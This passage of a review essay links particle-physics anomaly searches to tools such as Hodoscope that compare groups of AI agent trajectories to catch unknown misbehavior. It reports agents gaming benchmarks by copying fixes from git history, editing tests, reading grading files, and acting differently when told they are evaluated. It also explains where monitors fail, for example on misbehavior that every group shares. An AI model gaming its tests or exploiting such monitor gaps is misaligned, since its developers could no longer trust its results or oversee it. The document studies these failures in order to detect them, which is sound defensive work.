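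The 2019 paper also shows that the number of signal events matters separately from how distinctive they are. The researchers spread 10,000 background events evenly over a square and placed the signal in a smaller square at its center. As they reduced the number of signal events, they shrank the inner square so that a perfect cut would always give 15 sigma, which would be obvious to someone who knew where to look. About 95 percent of the networks found the signal when it had 300 events, about half when it had 150, and only about five percent when it had 75. The researchers suggest that their training settings may have contributed to the decline.

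Better background modeling does not remove this limit. Hallin and colleagues compared CATHODE with an "idealized" detector trained on window events and a perfectly simulated background. CATHODE matched it almost exactly, but neither could reach 3 sigma when the window contained fewer than about 2.5 signal events per 1,000 background events. In that data set, this was about 300 signal events among 121,000.

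The minimum amount of signal a classifier needs depends on the signal, the features and the amount of data. *The Interplay of Machine Learning–based Resonant Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) found that different methods agreed fairly consistently about which events looked most like signal when more than about 750 signal events were added, but their agreement fluctuated widely below that number. The paper suggests treating such instability as a warning that there is too little signal to learn from. This check is useful because it doesn't require labels.

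Physicists can also measure the limit for a particular signal by adding that signal to the data. In *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* (2025), the CMS Collaboration mixes a known number of simulated signal events into real data, retrains the classifiers, and measures what fraction of the signal they select. It does this five times with different signal events and averages the results, then repeats this for other amounts of signal. This takes a lot of computing. ATLAS had to train on the order of 10,000 networks for its first search of this kind, according to Nachman. The result applies only to the signal that was added, so a search that finds nothing may rule out a certain amount of one kind of signal while revealing little about another.

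### Comparisons on the LHC Olympics data

Researchers often compare these methods on simulated data from the LHC Olympics, a 2020 competition in finding hidden signals. The development set has one million background events with two jets and 100,000 signal events. The events are labeled, so researchers can choose how much signal to mix in and then check what each method found. In the signal events, a particle of 3.5 TeV decays into two lighter particles of 500 and 100 GeV, each of which produces a jet with two cores. A later version has three-core jets. *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection* (2026) still describes the set as a standard benchmark.

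Hallin and colleagues added 1,000 signal events to the full background. The mass window then contained 772 signal events and 121,352 background events, for a starting excess of 2.2 sigma. At its best threshold, CATHODE improved the significance by a factor of 14, compared with 11 for CWoLa Hunting and 6.5 for ANODE, an earlier method that estimates the densities of the data and the background separately and takes their ratio. ANODE had to learn the exact shape of the narrow signal peak, which is harder than training a classifier to pick it out.

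These factors are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers needed the labels to find the best threshold. In a real search, physicists have to choose one without knowing where the signal is.

Amram and Mantilla Suarez used a fixed threshold that kept three percent of events. The table shows the significance they obtained, in sigma, with two amounts of signal in the whole data set.

| Method of selecting events | 0.3% signal | 0.1% signal |
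|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Autoencoder | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| CWoLa Hunting | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| Tag N' Train with a mass window | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Classifier trained on labels | more than 10 | 8 |

With 0.3 percent signal, both weakly supervised methods raised an unremarkable excess to near the discovery threshold. With 0.1 percent, none of the anomaly detectors reached 2 sigma, though a classifier trained on labels still found the signal easily. The comparison favored the methods with a mass window, because the researchers already knew the signal's mass and placed the window around it.

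Hallin and colleagues got better results than those in the last column, although their 1,000 signal events were also 0.1 percent of the total. Amram and Mantilla Suarez trained on batches of 200,000 events, which at that rate contain only about 200 signal events each. Their networks also learned from images with 1,600 pixels per jet, whereas Hallin and colleagues used four well-chosen numbers per event. More signal events and fewer inputs both make it easier to tell a real pattern from chance, and together with the different thresholds they probably explain most of the gap.

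Collins and colleagues (2021) measured how rare a signal has to be before an autoencoder does better than CWoLa Hunting. They added a signal with two three-core jets to the Olympics background. When both jets had a mass of 500 GeV and the window contained four signal events per 1,000 background events, CWoLa Hunting raised the excess to 7.6 sigma and the autoencoder raised it to 4.1. With 2.4 signal events per 1,000, CWoLa Hunting reached 2.6 sigma and the autoencoder reached 3.1. These figures come from single runs, but repeated runs also showed the autoencoder starting to do better when the signal fell to about three events per 1,000.

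When the signal jets had a mass of 300 GeV, the autoencoder no longer helped at low signal levels. It had learned that heavy jets are rare, so it gave the heaviest background jets higher scores than the signal. A strict cut on the score removed the signal and kept those background jets. CWoLa Hunting could find signals of either mass, given enough events. So the autoencoder did better only when the signal was too rare for CWoLa Hunting and stranger than nearly all the background.

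The autoencoder's AUC for the 300 GeV signal was still fairly good, but a search keeps only the top-scoring one percent of events or less, so a detector's performance in that range matters much more than its average performance.

The CMS Collaboration compared newer versions of the methods on its own simulations. When given the same input features, CATHODE did best, followed by Tag N' Train and then CWoLa Hunting. CATHODE could use information from both jets together, while the other two scored each jet separately. On a signal with three-core jets, each method selected between 20 and 40 percent of the signal events at a threshold that kept one percent of the background, but their selections did not overlap much. Running several methods could catch signals that a single method would miss, though each additional search adds another chance of a false alarm.

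The CMS team also measured how much performance the methods lose because the signal is unknown. For comparison, it trained ordinary classifiers on labeled signal events, using the same features as the anomaly detectors. The labeled classifiers' improvement in significance was two to eight times as large as the anomaly detectors' improvement in the search's sensitivity. A small part of that gap came from uncertainties that the team included in one measure but not the other.

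Adding features can help a classifier find some signals and hurt it on others. CMS ran a second version of CATHODE that also received a score for whether each jet contained a bottom quark. It did better on every signal that produced bottom quarks but worse on the others, because for those signals the extra features only added random differences for the classifier to learn.

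## What have model-agnostic searches found so far?

The plain bump hunt assumes little about a new particle except that it has a definite mass, and it has helped physicists discover many particles, including the Higgs boson. The broader searches have not discovered any new particles, but physicists have tested them on known signals, which gives a better idea of what the methods can find.

### Comparing hundreds of final states with prediction

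The older kind of broad search sorts events by final state, meaning the combination of particles and jets in the detector, such as two muons and one jet. Physicists simulate what the Standard Model predicts for each final state and look for disagreements with the data.

CDF, an experiment at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, divided its events into 399 final states and scanned 5,036 mass distributions (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026, *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*). Its Vista program compared event counts and the shapes of distributions with the Standard Model prediction, its Bump Hunter looked for narrow peaks in mass, and its Sleuth program looked for excesses among events with unusually large total momentum perpendicular to the beam. Henderson (2008), in *Results Of A Model-Independent Global Search For New Physics At CDF*, reports no sign of physics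 beyond the Standard Model.

At D0, the Tevatron's other large experiment, four of 180 final states disagreed significantly with the prediction, according to *Model Independent Searches for New Physics at the Fermilab Tevatron Collider* (2009). The physicists already knew that their simulation had problems modeling all four, so they did not claim a discovery. A later D0 search, *Model independent search for new phenomena in pp(bar) collisions* (2011), found broad excesses in two final states. A new particle or a mistake in the simulation can cause such a disagreement, and physicists cannot tell which from the search alone.

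ATLAS and CMS ran similar searches at the LHC. In *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* (2018), ATLAS sorted events into 704 classes, kept 686 for the statistical analysis, and scanned two measures of mass in each. The search did not lead to a new particle. The CMS version is called MUSiC. According to *Search for new phenomena in leptonic final states at CMS* (2021), it used data from 2016 and covered 498 classes defined by their exact contents, 571 that allow any additional particles, and 530 that allow only additional jets. *MUSiC* (2020) reports no significant deviations.

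*The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) points out that the accuracy of their simulations limits how sensitive these searches can be. The searches also cannot examine many features of an event together. If physicists divided each of six features into ten ranges, they would have a million combinations, and most would contain few events or none. Physicists use machine learning partly to get around this limit.

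### The LHC Olympics black boxes

Entrants in the LHC Olympics used the development data to practice for a blind test. The organizers prepared three "black boxes" of simulated events and asked entrants whether each contained a new particle and, if so, what it was like. They changed the simulation settings from box to box, so the background in the practice data never exactly matched the background in the boxes.

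| Box | Contents | Blind entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 834 signal events among a million, from a 3.8 TeV particle | Four of nine gave roughly the right mass |
| 2 | No signal | Four of five reported a particle |
| 3 | 3,200 signal events, from a 4.2 TeV particle that decays in two ways | None of five found it |

Three of the four successful entries for Box 1 came within 200 GeV of the true mass, and the fourth was correct within its own stated uncertainty. About one of nine random guesses between 3 and 6 TeV would fall within 200 GeV, so the entrants did better than chance. Tag N' Train was one of the three. Another, which compared estimated densities, was the only entry that also described the signal's other properties accurately.

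The third was a supervised classifier trained on the practice signal, and its author later wrote that it might not have picked up any real signal. Another team used a supervised classifier and reported a particle of 3.5 TeV decaying into particles of 500 and 100 GeV, which were the masses in the practice data. The correct masses for the lighter particles were 732 and 378 GeV. A manual search found a bump in the data, but a simulation setting had produced it.

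The four false alarms in Box 2 were at masses between 4.2 and 5 TeV. Events are scarce at high masses, and Kasieczka and colleagues suggest that anomaly detectors may be vulnerable there.

The organizers designed the signal in Box 3 to be hard to find. The particle decayed into two jets in 1,200 events and three jets in 2,000, so that neither group alone would give a significant excess. The two-jet decays also produced ordinary gluon jets, which left little for methods that look for unusual jets to detect. One team reported no signal, and the others described particles that were not there.

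Several teams submitted improved results after the organizers revealed the answers. One team that had reported a particle in Box 2 no longer found one there, and it saw an excess near the right mass in Box 1. The blind entries are better evidence because teams could not adjust their methods to fit the answers.

### The CMS search for unusual jets

CMS published its first machine-learning search of this kind as *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions* (2024). It searched collisions from 2016 to 2018 for a particle with a mass of 1.8 to 6 TeV that decays into two lighter particles, each of which produces a jet. CMS assumed that the heavy particle would make a narrow peak in mass and that the jets would look different from ordinary ones, but did not specify how. The number of events fell from about 4.5 million in the lowest mass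 window to 1,300 in the highest.

CMS ran five methods side by side: a variational autoencoder, CWoLa Hunting, Tag N' Train, CATHODE and QUAK. It also ran a second version of CATHODE that looks for bottom quarks. Heavy events are rare, so the autoencoder would have flagged them for their mass alone. CMS prevented this by varying the threshold with mass so that it kept the same share of events at every mass.

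QUAK is a compromise between a model-agnostic search and a dedicated one. Its networks learn what simulated background and several groups of simulated signals look like. It then favors events that are unlike the background and resemble at least one signal group. When CMS left a signal out of the training set, QUAK's sensitivity to that signal fell by about 30 percent.

Each method kept only its most anomalous events, and CMS then looked for a bump in their masses. The fraction kept varied, though Vami summarizes it as one percent. CATHODE kept one percent. CWoLa Hunting and Tag N' Train kept one percent at low masses and up to five percent at high masses, where a stricter cut would have left too few events to fit. The autoencoder search kept ten percent, and QUAK added events until it reached a minimum number.

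No method found an excess above 3 sigma. The largest was 2.9 sigma, at 2.3 TeV, from the version of CATHODE that looks for bottom quarks. Ordinary CATHODE had a 2.2-sigma excess at the same mass, but the two versions share most of their inputs, so the second result does not independently confirm the first. QUAK's largest excess was 2.6 sigma at 4.7 TeV, and the autoencoder's was 2.3 sigma at 4.9 TeV. The other two methods found nothing above 1.5 sigma.

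At one mass chosen in advance, background alone would produce a 2.9-sigma excess about once in 540 tries. But CMS tested masses every 100 GeV with each of six anomaly detection methods, or roughly 250 combinations, so one excess of this size is not very surprising.

CMS judged the search's sensitivity by comparing it with an inclusive search, a bump hunt with no selection on jet structure. For four benchmark signals, the inclusive search needed 2.6 to 6.4 times as much signal to make a discovery as the best anomaly detector did. The difference was largest for a signal with two six-core jets. CMS had previously designed a dedicated search for another of the four signals, and that search set considerably stricter limits than any of the anomaly detectors.

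So for these signals, anomaly detection falls between the two. But CMS also calculated limits for a longer list of signals, and the best anomaly detector did worse than the inclusive search for 7 of 22 signals at 3 TeV and 11 of 21 at 5 TeV. The detectors were particularly weak when only one of the two jets was unusual. They also did poorly when the lighter particles were very light, because the quarks from such a particle travel so close together that they look like an ordinary single-core jet. When a signal looks ordinary to the detector, the cut removes it along with the background, which leaves the search less sensitive than one with no cut.

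### ATLAS and the newest results

ATLAS was the first to search for new particles with weak supervision, but its classifier used only the masses of the two jets. A similar method that CMS tried on two simulated signals did not reach 3 sigma at any signal strength tested.

The 2025 ATLAS search, *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, added measures of how many cores each jet has. It made two separate background estimates, one by correcting simulated events to match real sideband events and the other by transforming sideband events to look as they would inside the mass window. The largest excess was 1.26 sigma. The lowest window had a deficit of almost 3 sigma, which did not appear when ATLAS ran the analysis on test data.

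ATLAS originally planned eight windows but dropped one because it failed these tests, which required data that looked real but contained no signal. One way the team produced such data was to keep a small random fraction of the real events, so that any signal would be too weak to notice, then train a generative network on them to produce a full-sized set. To check this method, the team planted a signal strong enough to give a 3-sigma excess in a separate sample and found that the excess disappeared after the same steps.

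ATLAS has also run three searches with autoencoders, and none found a new particle. Vami's summary of the CMS program, from a conference in summer 2026, reports no discovery either. Anomaly-detecting triggers at CMS selected more than four billion events in 2024, but searching them for new particles is still listed as a next step. CMS is also preparing a search for anomalies in events with two muons.

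### Planting a known signal

When a search finds nothing, physicists need to know what it could have found. They measure this with an injection test, in which they add simulated signal to the data and rerun the search, as CMS did to find the limits of its classifiers. They start with no added signal, to check for false alarms, then add increasing amounts and record how large an excess the search finds each time.

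Retraining the classifiers for each amount of signal makes a large difference. When the CMS data contained almost no signal, the classifiers selected about the same share of signal events as of background events, between one and five percent. When the data contained plenty of signal, they selected 20 to 50 percent of the signal events. Testing an already trained classifier on a few extra signal events would therefore give the wrong selection rate.

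ATLAS planted about 20 different signals, each just large enough to give a 3-sigma excess in a simple count. The search gave more than 3 sigma for most of them, so the classifier had made those signals easier to detect, but it gave less than 3 sigma for some.

Injection tests also let physicists use a search that finds nothing to limit how many of a given particle the LHC could have produced. For a 3 TeV particle that decays into two six-core jets, CMS could expect to rule out production of more than about 510 in the detector over the three years. With the inclusive search, that limit would have been about 3,600.

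### Finding the top quark without labels

Simulated signals may be cleaner than real ones, so CMS also tested weak supervision on a real particle known to be in the data. *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states* describes how the team looked for pairs of top quarks without labels.

The team randomly labeled the two jets in each event first and second. It split events into two groups by whether the first jet's mass was inside a chosen window, then trained a classifier to tell the groups apart using only the second jet. As in Tag N' Train, this relies on the two jets being nearly independent in background events but not in signal events. The team then kept the events whose second jet was among the most anomalous 0.1 percent and looked for a peak in the first jet's mass.

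Top pairs made up only about one percent of events near the top quark's mass. With windows of 105–220 GeV and 145–250 GeV, they stood out after the cut at more than 10 sigma, by a rough estimate. The best classifier's improvement in significance was only about 15 percent below that of a classifier trained on labeled simulations. The team could also work out what it had found, because the selected jets had three cores, contained bottom quarks and had masses near 190 GeV. Those masses were above the top quark's 173 GeV because the team had not calibrated that measurement.

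This is good evidence that weak supervision works on real data, but the test was easier than a real search. The team chose features known to suit top quarks, and it knew roughly where to put the windows. With a third window, at 65–150 GeV, the classifier did not learn to recognize top quarks. The team could tell that it had missed something only because it knew the top quarks were there, and in a search for an unknown particle, the same result would have looked as if there was nothing to find.

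### What an empty record means

These searches have discovered no new particles, but that record does not show whether the methods work. A detector that never flagged anything would have the same record, and the hundreds of dedicated searches since the Higgs discovery have also found none. The evidence that the methods can find something comes from the injection tests, the top quark and, to a lesser extent, Box 1.

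These results are more informative about false alarms. CMS and ATLAS ran many anomaly detectors over many mass windows without announcing a particle that later turned out not to exist, whereas four of five LHC Olympics entries reported a particle in a dataset that contained none. The experiments' precautions probably explain much of the difference. Both tested each method on data with little or no signal, and ATLAS discarded a window where its method failed. They also required a much larger excess before claiming a discovery.

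Finding nothing new would be more worrying for an agent monitor than for an LHC search. Nobody knows whether the LHC is producing undiscovered particles, but agents have already misbehaved in ways their developers did not anticipate. A monitor that found no new kinds of misbehavior in millions of runs would probably be missing some.

### The same tests for an agent monitor

For an injection test of agents, researchers could take a month of real runs and add some that contain a known failure, such as an agent disguising a password to get it past a scanner. They might add the failure to one in 100,000 runs at first, then one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Each time, they would retrain the detector, set its threshold again and send the flagged runs to the usual reviewers, with no extra time to review them. This would show how common the failure has to be before the reviewers start to notice it.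 A round with nothing added would show how many false alarms they normally deal with.

The failures should be kinds that nobody used to build the monitor, for the same reason that CMS left signals out of QUAK's training. They also need to look like real runs. Physicists have detailed simulations of how a new particle would appear in their detectors. But a language model asked to write a misbehaving run may leave traces of its own style, and the monitor could learn to spot those traces instead of the misbehavior.

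Researchers have done parts of this test. Advani, and separately Liu and colleagues, planted faults in good trajectories. But about half of their test trajectories were faulty, far more than a real monitor would face, and they did not test how performance changed as faults became rarer. OpenAI's replay covered only known failures. It is unclear whether anyone has run the full test on an agent monitor, with failures at realistic rates and retraining at each step, so the case for the test rests mainly on the analogy with physics.

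In the equivalent of the top-quark test, researchers would hide what they know about a real failure already in the logs and see whether the monitor finds it. Anthropic's four break-ins would be a poor choice for a method that compares groups, since four cases among 481 million transcripts is millions of times rarer than the top quarks were. A more common problem would be fairer, such as the broken search tool that Taxi's users discovered. If engineers know when the tool broke and when they fixed it, they can check the monitor's answer without labeling every run by hand. The Taxi discovery is close to such a test, but because nobody knew about the fault beforehand, it cannot show how often the method would miss one.

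## Does comparing groups of agent trajectories expose unknown misbehavior?

Weakly supervised searches look for a new particle by comparing two groups of events, without labels for individual events. Agent runs can also be grouped, because developers normally know each run's model, task and date. If one group contains more of some misbehavior than another, comparing them could point to it before anyone has described it.

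*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool for comparing groups of agent trajectories. The researchers built it partly because language-model judges can miss unfamiliar kinds of cheating. On SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix bugs in real software, some agents had looked up the official fix in the project's git history, the record of all changes to its code. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the commands used to do this, it called the command "a routine investigation step". It recognized the problem only after they described the exploit. This is a single example, but *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) adds that monitors often accepted agents' sophisticated excuses for cheating.

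### How Hodoscope works

Hodoscope treats each tool call as a separate action and works in five steps:

1. A language model summarizes the action in about ten words on what the agent did and ten on why. It leaves out the names of files, libraries and functions, so a search for a function definition gets nearly the same summary in any codebase.
2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
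3. An algorithm called t-SNE places all the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
4. For each group, the program estimates how densely its actions are packed at every point on the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. A person reads actions from the places where the difference is large and decides whether anything is wrong.

To estimate density, the program replaces each action with a small bell curve and adds the curves up. It scales the total to one for every group, so a group with more runs does not look denser everywhere. With K groups, the density difference for group g at point p is

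Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p),

where f_g is the density of group g and the sum covers every other group h. Suppose one patch of the map holds 10 percent of one model's actions, and 1, 2 and 3 percent of three other models' actions. The average for the others is 2 percent, so the first model has a surplus of 8 percentage points there. A patch that holds 30 percent of every model's actions has no surplus, however busy it is.

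A reviewer can explore the map, which shows surpluses in red, or follow a ranked list. Hodoscope scores each action for the list by multiplying a weight that rises with Δ by the distance to the nearest action already listed. The list therefore starts in the most distinctive patch and then moves to others. Ranking by surplus alone would give the reviewer many near-copies of the same action.

### The Commit0 loophole

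The Commit0 benchmark removes most of the code from a real software project and tests whether an agent can write it again. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it. The map for MiniMax-M2.5 had a distinctive cluster of git-history commands, which made up 163 of the model's 940 actions. The benchmark's designers had left the project's old git history in place, and the agent was copying the original code from it.

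This loophole was previously unknown. OpenHands, which runs the benchmark as part of a public ranking, removed the history and tested the models again. Neubig (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index*, gives the scores and running times before and after the fix:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
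| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The result for MiniMax-M2.5 is convincing, because the trajectories show the copying and the model took almost four times as long without it. The other results are less clear. Every score is a multiple of one-sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks, and each of the other four models solved only two fewer after the fix. Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of that, and DeepSeek's model became faster, which is odd if it had lost a shortcut. Neubig still thinks that several models used the history to some degree, and Zhong and colleagues say that Claude Opus did too. So Hodoscope probably found a failure that several models shared, and found it because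 one of them used the history far more than the rest.

### Two known problems

The other two tests rediscovered known misbehavior. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Zhong and colleagues compared GPT-5's actions on these tasks with its actions on the original, solvable versions. The comparison produced separate clusters for editing the tests, adding special cases to the code, and storing hidden variables to satisfy the tests.

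The third test returned to the git-history problem on SWE-bench. The developers of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 had evaluated it with an outdated setup that exposed future fixes. When the researchers compared the model with four others, 79 "git log" commands among its 4,006 actions formed a visible cluster.

Each of the three investigations took under ten minutes of reading and no more than 12 actions. The paper describes the rediscoveries as blind, but two of its three authors had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they had a good idea of what cheating on it looked like. The Commit0 finding is better evidence that the tool can help people find something new.

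### How much reading it saves

To measure how much the rankings reduce a reviewer's reading, the researchers wrote strict rules to identify clear cases of misbehavior, such as editing a test file. They then counted how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first clear case. They repeated this ten times for each benchmark, using a random half of the actions each time. The table shows the average position of the first clear case under different rankings.

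| Ranking | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without subtracting other groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density weighting | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Outliers first | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope cut the reading by a factor of 6 on Commit0 and 23 on ImpossibleBench, compared with reading in random order. The reduction was larger on ImpossibleBench partly because clear cases made up only 1.1 percent of actions there, compared with 17.3 percent on Commit0.

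The outlier ranking used HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, to learn clusters from the other groups' actions, then put the target group's worst-fitting actions first. Although Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its settings, it did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks and worse than random order on SWE-bench. An action can fit badly because it is a one-off or because it belongs to a pattern that only one model shows. HDBSCAN does not distinguish between these cases, whereas Hodoscope searches for regions where one group's actions are dense and the other groups' actions are sparse.

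The second row of the table weakens the case for comparing groups, because most of the evidence that the comparison matters comes from one benchmark. On Commit0 and SWE-bench, a ranking based only on where the target group's own actions were densest did about as well as the full method. Subtracting the other groups did raise the number of clear cases among the first 20 actions on Commit0 from 3.7 to 5.6. But it made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the position without subtraction also varied widely between repetitions.

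The measurements also assume that the reviewer recognizes misbehavior on sight, and they cover only the group already known to contain it. Someone who did not know which of the 15 Commit0 models to inspect could read the first four actions from each, or 60 in total, which is still very few out of 18,503. The position of the first case also does not show how many other kinds of misbehavior a reviewer would miss by stopping there.

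The method is fairly cheap. Summarizing and embedding about 11,900 actions cost roughly $35, or about $3,000 per million. Using older, weaker models for those steps gave similar results, with the first clear case at positions 2, 2 and 4.

### How closely it matches CWoLa

Zhong and colleagues do not refer to the particle-physics methods, but the parts of Hodoscope correspond fairly well to those of CWoLa Hunting:

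| CWoLa Hunting | Hodoscope |
|---|---|
| Signal region | The group under inspection |
| Sidebands | All the other groups |
| Features other than mass | Summaries without project-specific names |
| Classifier score | Density difference |
| Count of excess events | A person's reading of selected actions |

CWoLa works only if the signal is more common in one group than in the other. This condition held in all three of Hodoscope's tests, and it is plausible when a new model has learned a trick that older ones have not. ImpossibleBench was an unusually favorable case, because its designers built one of the two groups to provoke cheating.

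CWoLa also needs the background to look the same in both groups, which is much less likely to hold for agents. Physicists can interpolate between sidebands, but there is no similar way to do this between two language models. One model may prefer to read whole files while another searches for keywords, and this harmless difference would produce a cluster just as misbehavior would. Zhong and colleagues accept this, so they leave the judgment to a person.

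The summaries help by removing some irrelevant differences. Raw commands contain names that identify the agent's project, much as a jet's momentum can reveal the mass window. Without summaries, the first clear case on SWE-bench dropped from position 3 to position 31.

The two methods also rank events differently. The ideal CWoLa ranking depends on the ratio of two densities, while Hodoscope subtracts one from the other. Suppose two patches of the map have the same area. The first holds 10 percent of the target group's actions and 5 percent of everyone else's, and the second holds 1 percent and 0.01 percent. Subtraction ranks the first patch higher (5 points versus 0.99), while the ratio ranks the second higher (100 versus 2). The ratio looks better for finding a rare violation, but it becomes unreliable where the other groups have almost no actions, because one action more or less can change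 it greatly.

Subtracting densities also makes the result depend on how t-SNE spaces the points. If t-SNE spreads a cluster over twice the area, the difference in density halves and the cluster could fall in the ranking, but the ratio of the densities would stay the same. Hodoscope's density difference is a visual guide with no test of statistical significance, whereas CWoLa Hunting produces a count and a p-value.

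### Misbehavior common to every group

A comparison cannot reveal what all the groups have in common. Suppose some misbehavior makes up a share a of the actions in m of the K groups, and never occurs in the rest. Each affected group then has a surplus of

a − a(m − 1)/(K − 1) = a(K − m)/(K − 1).

With 15 groups, misbehavior in only one of them produces the full surplus a. If five groups share it, each has 71 percent of that surplus, which helps explain how Hodoscope could find the Commit0 loophole even though several models probably used it. The surplus falls to 7 percent of a if 14 groups share the misbehavior and to zero if all 15 do. With only two groups, misbehavior that is equally common in both leaves no surplus.

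Zhong and colleagues list this among the tool's limits. They also note that Hodoscope needs at least two groups to compare, and that misbehavior in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would be hard to find with Hodoscope because it was a single form.

Developers can partly address the problem of shared failures by grouping the same runs differently. The *Hodoscope* documentation lists model, score and task as possible groupings, and allows any other recorded field. If every model had used the Commit0 loophole equally, comparing models would not have revealed it, but comparing Commit0 with other benchmarks might have shown a surplus of git-history commands. That comparison would also show legitimate differences between the benchmarks, so the reviewer would have more to read.

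Comparing dates could reveal a failure that began with a software update, but not one that was there from the start. A failure that is equally common across all models, tasks and dates does not show up in any of these comparisons. In Dar's study, comparing the four agents would not have revealed the warnings that all of them got wrong.

Other methods look for failures without comparing groups. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from the social sciences in which researchers build categories from their material instead of choosing them beforehand. The system, AutoTraceGT, uses several language-model agents to label behavior in trajectories, group the labels into broader categories, and continue until further reading adds nothing new. Across six collections of trajectories, its categories covered 73 to 91 percent of the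 failure types listed by human annotators and included some patterns the annotators had missed.

AutoTraceGT can still create a category for a failure common to every model. But a language model has to detect the relevant behavior and describe it usefully, and the git-history example suggests this could be difficult when each step looks routine.

*AgentSpy* (2026) describes a system that instead records what the agent's programs do on the computer, including the commands they run, the files they open and the hosts they contact. It found that, among runs that had passed all their tests, 7 percent read the grading files and 18 percent included activity unrelated to the task. Reading a grading file does not prove that the agent cheated, but it is worth checking even if every model does it. Hodoscope's summaries leave out file names, so an agent that opens the grading file might get the same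 summary as one that opens any other file.

### Comparing what models write

Similar methods, often called "diffing", compare whole models or collections of text. Researchers have mostly tested them on single answers to prompts, not on agents' trajectories, so the results are only indirect evidence about agent monitoring.

One approach uses a sparse autoencoder, which expands its input rather than compressing it as the physicists' autoencoders do. It turns a language model's internal activity into tens of thousands of numbers, nearly all zero at any moment. Each number, called a feature, tends to match a recognizable concept, such as mentions of dogs.

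In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) run texts from any source through one "reader" model and record which features become active. To compare two collections, they calculate the share of texts in each that contain a given feature, then subtract one share from the other. With more than two, they subtract the highest share among the other collections, whereas Hodoscope subtracts the average. Subtracting the highest share is stricter, because a habit disappears from the results if even one other model has it to the same degree.

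Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on collections with known differences. A language model scored how well the top five features matched the true difference, giving 1 for a match and 0.5 for something related. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice.

They then compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models, using a language model to check each proposed difference against every answer. Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. In another comparison, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated made structured reasoning 19 points more common in its answers to coding problems. Test runs may therefore be an unreliable background for real ones, because a model may behave differently when told about the test.

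Jiang and colleagues found larger differences, on average, with sparse autoencoders than by asking a language model to compare the answers directly. The language-model approach also cost two to eight times as much.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, got a more even result after improving the language-model approach. In their version, a language model lists the differences between two models' answers to each prompt. A program clusters these differences, and the language model turns each cluster into a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Jiang and colleagues saw the clearest advantage when comparing one model with many others, while Kempf and colleagues compared models only in pairs.

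Kempf and colleagues generated the hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts and also tested them on 500 new ones. For each new pair of answers, a judge chose the one that fit the hypothesis better, or neither. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge chose an answer. Its accuracy is the share of those choices in which the chosen answer came from the predicted model, so guessing would give about 50 percent.

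One experiment compared an ordinary model with a version trained on risky financial advice. Both approaches found that the altered version gave harmful advice. The language-model approach's hypothesis about this had 100 percent accuracy but only 3.4 percent frequency. It also found that the altered version gave much shorter answers, a hypothesis with 94.2 percent accuracy and 82.6 percent frequency.

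Earlier work had combined the two measures into one score, frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). The score is 0.03 for the harmful advice and 0.73 for the shorter answers, so sorting by it would rank the harmless difference far above the dangerous one. Hodoscope's density difference could cause a similar problem, since it also favors common habits over rare ones.

In a second experiment, neither approach discovered that the model had been trained to assume its user was female. Both instead reported real side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Few of the prompts gave the model a chance to show its assumption, and it never stated the assumption outright. Comparing answers cannot reveal a tendency that does not appear in them, so the choice of prompts limits what these methods can find.

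In a third experiment, both approaches found undocumented differences between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the newer version used more tables. The researchers confirmed this by counting tables, which appeared in 13.9 percent of the newer version's answers and 0.7 percent of the older one's.

### Comparing models from the inside

A crosscoder learns one set of features from the internal activity of two models as they process the same text. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) modified the method so that some features can describe only one of the models, hoping these features would capture differences in behavior.

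In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, the crosscoder reserved 6,553 features for each model. Claude flagged 351 of the Llama features and 251 of the Qwen features as potentially important, but the researchers present only five as clear cases. Many of the flagged features covered general safety topics, such as hacking or violence. These often appeared in both models' reserved sets, so they were probably not exclusive to either model.

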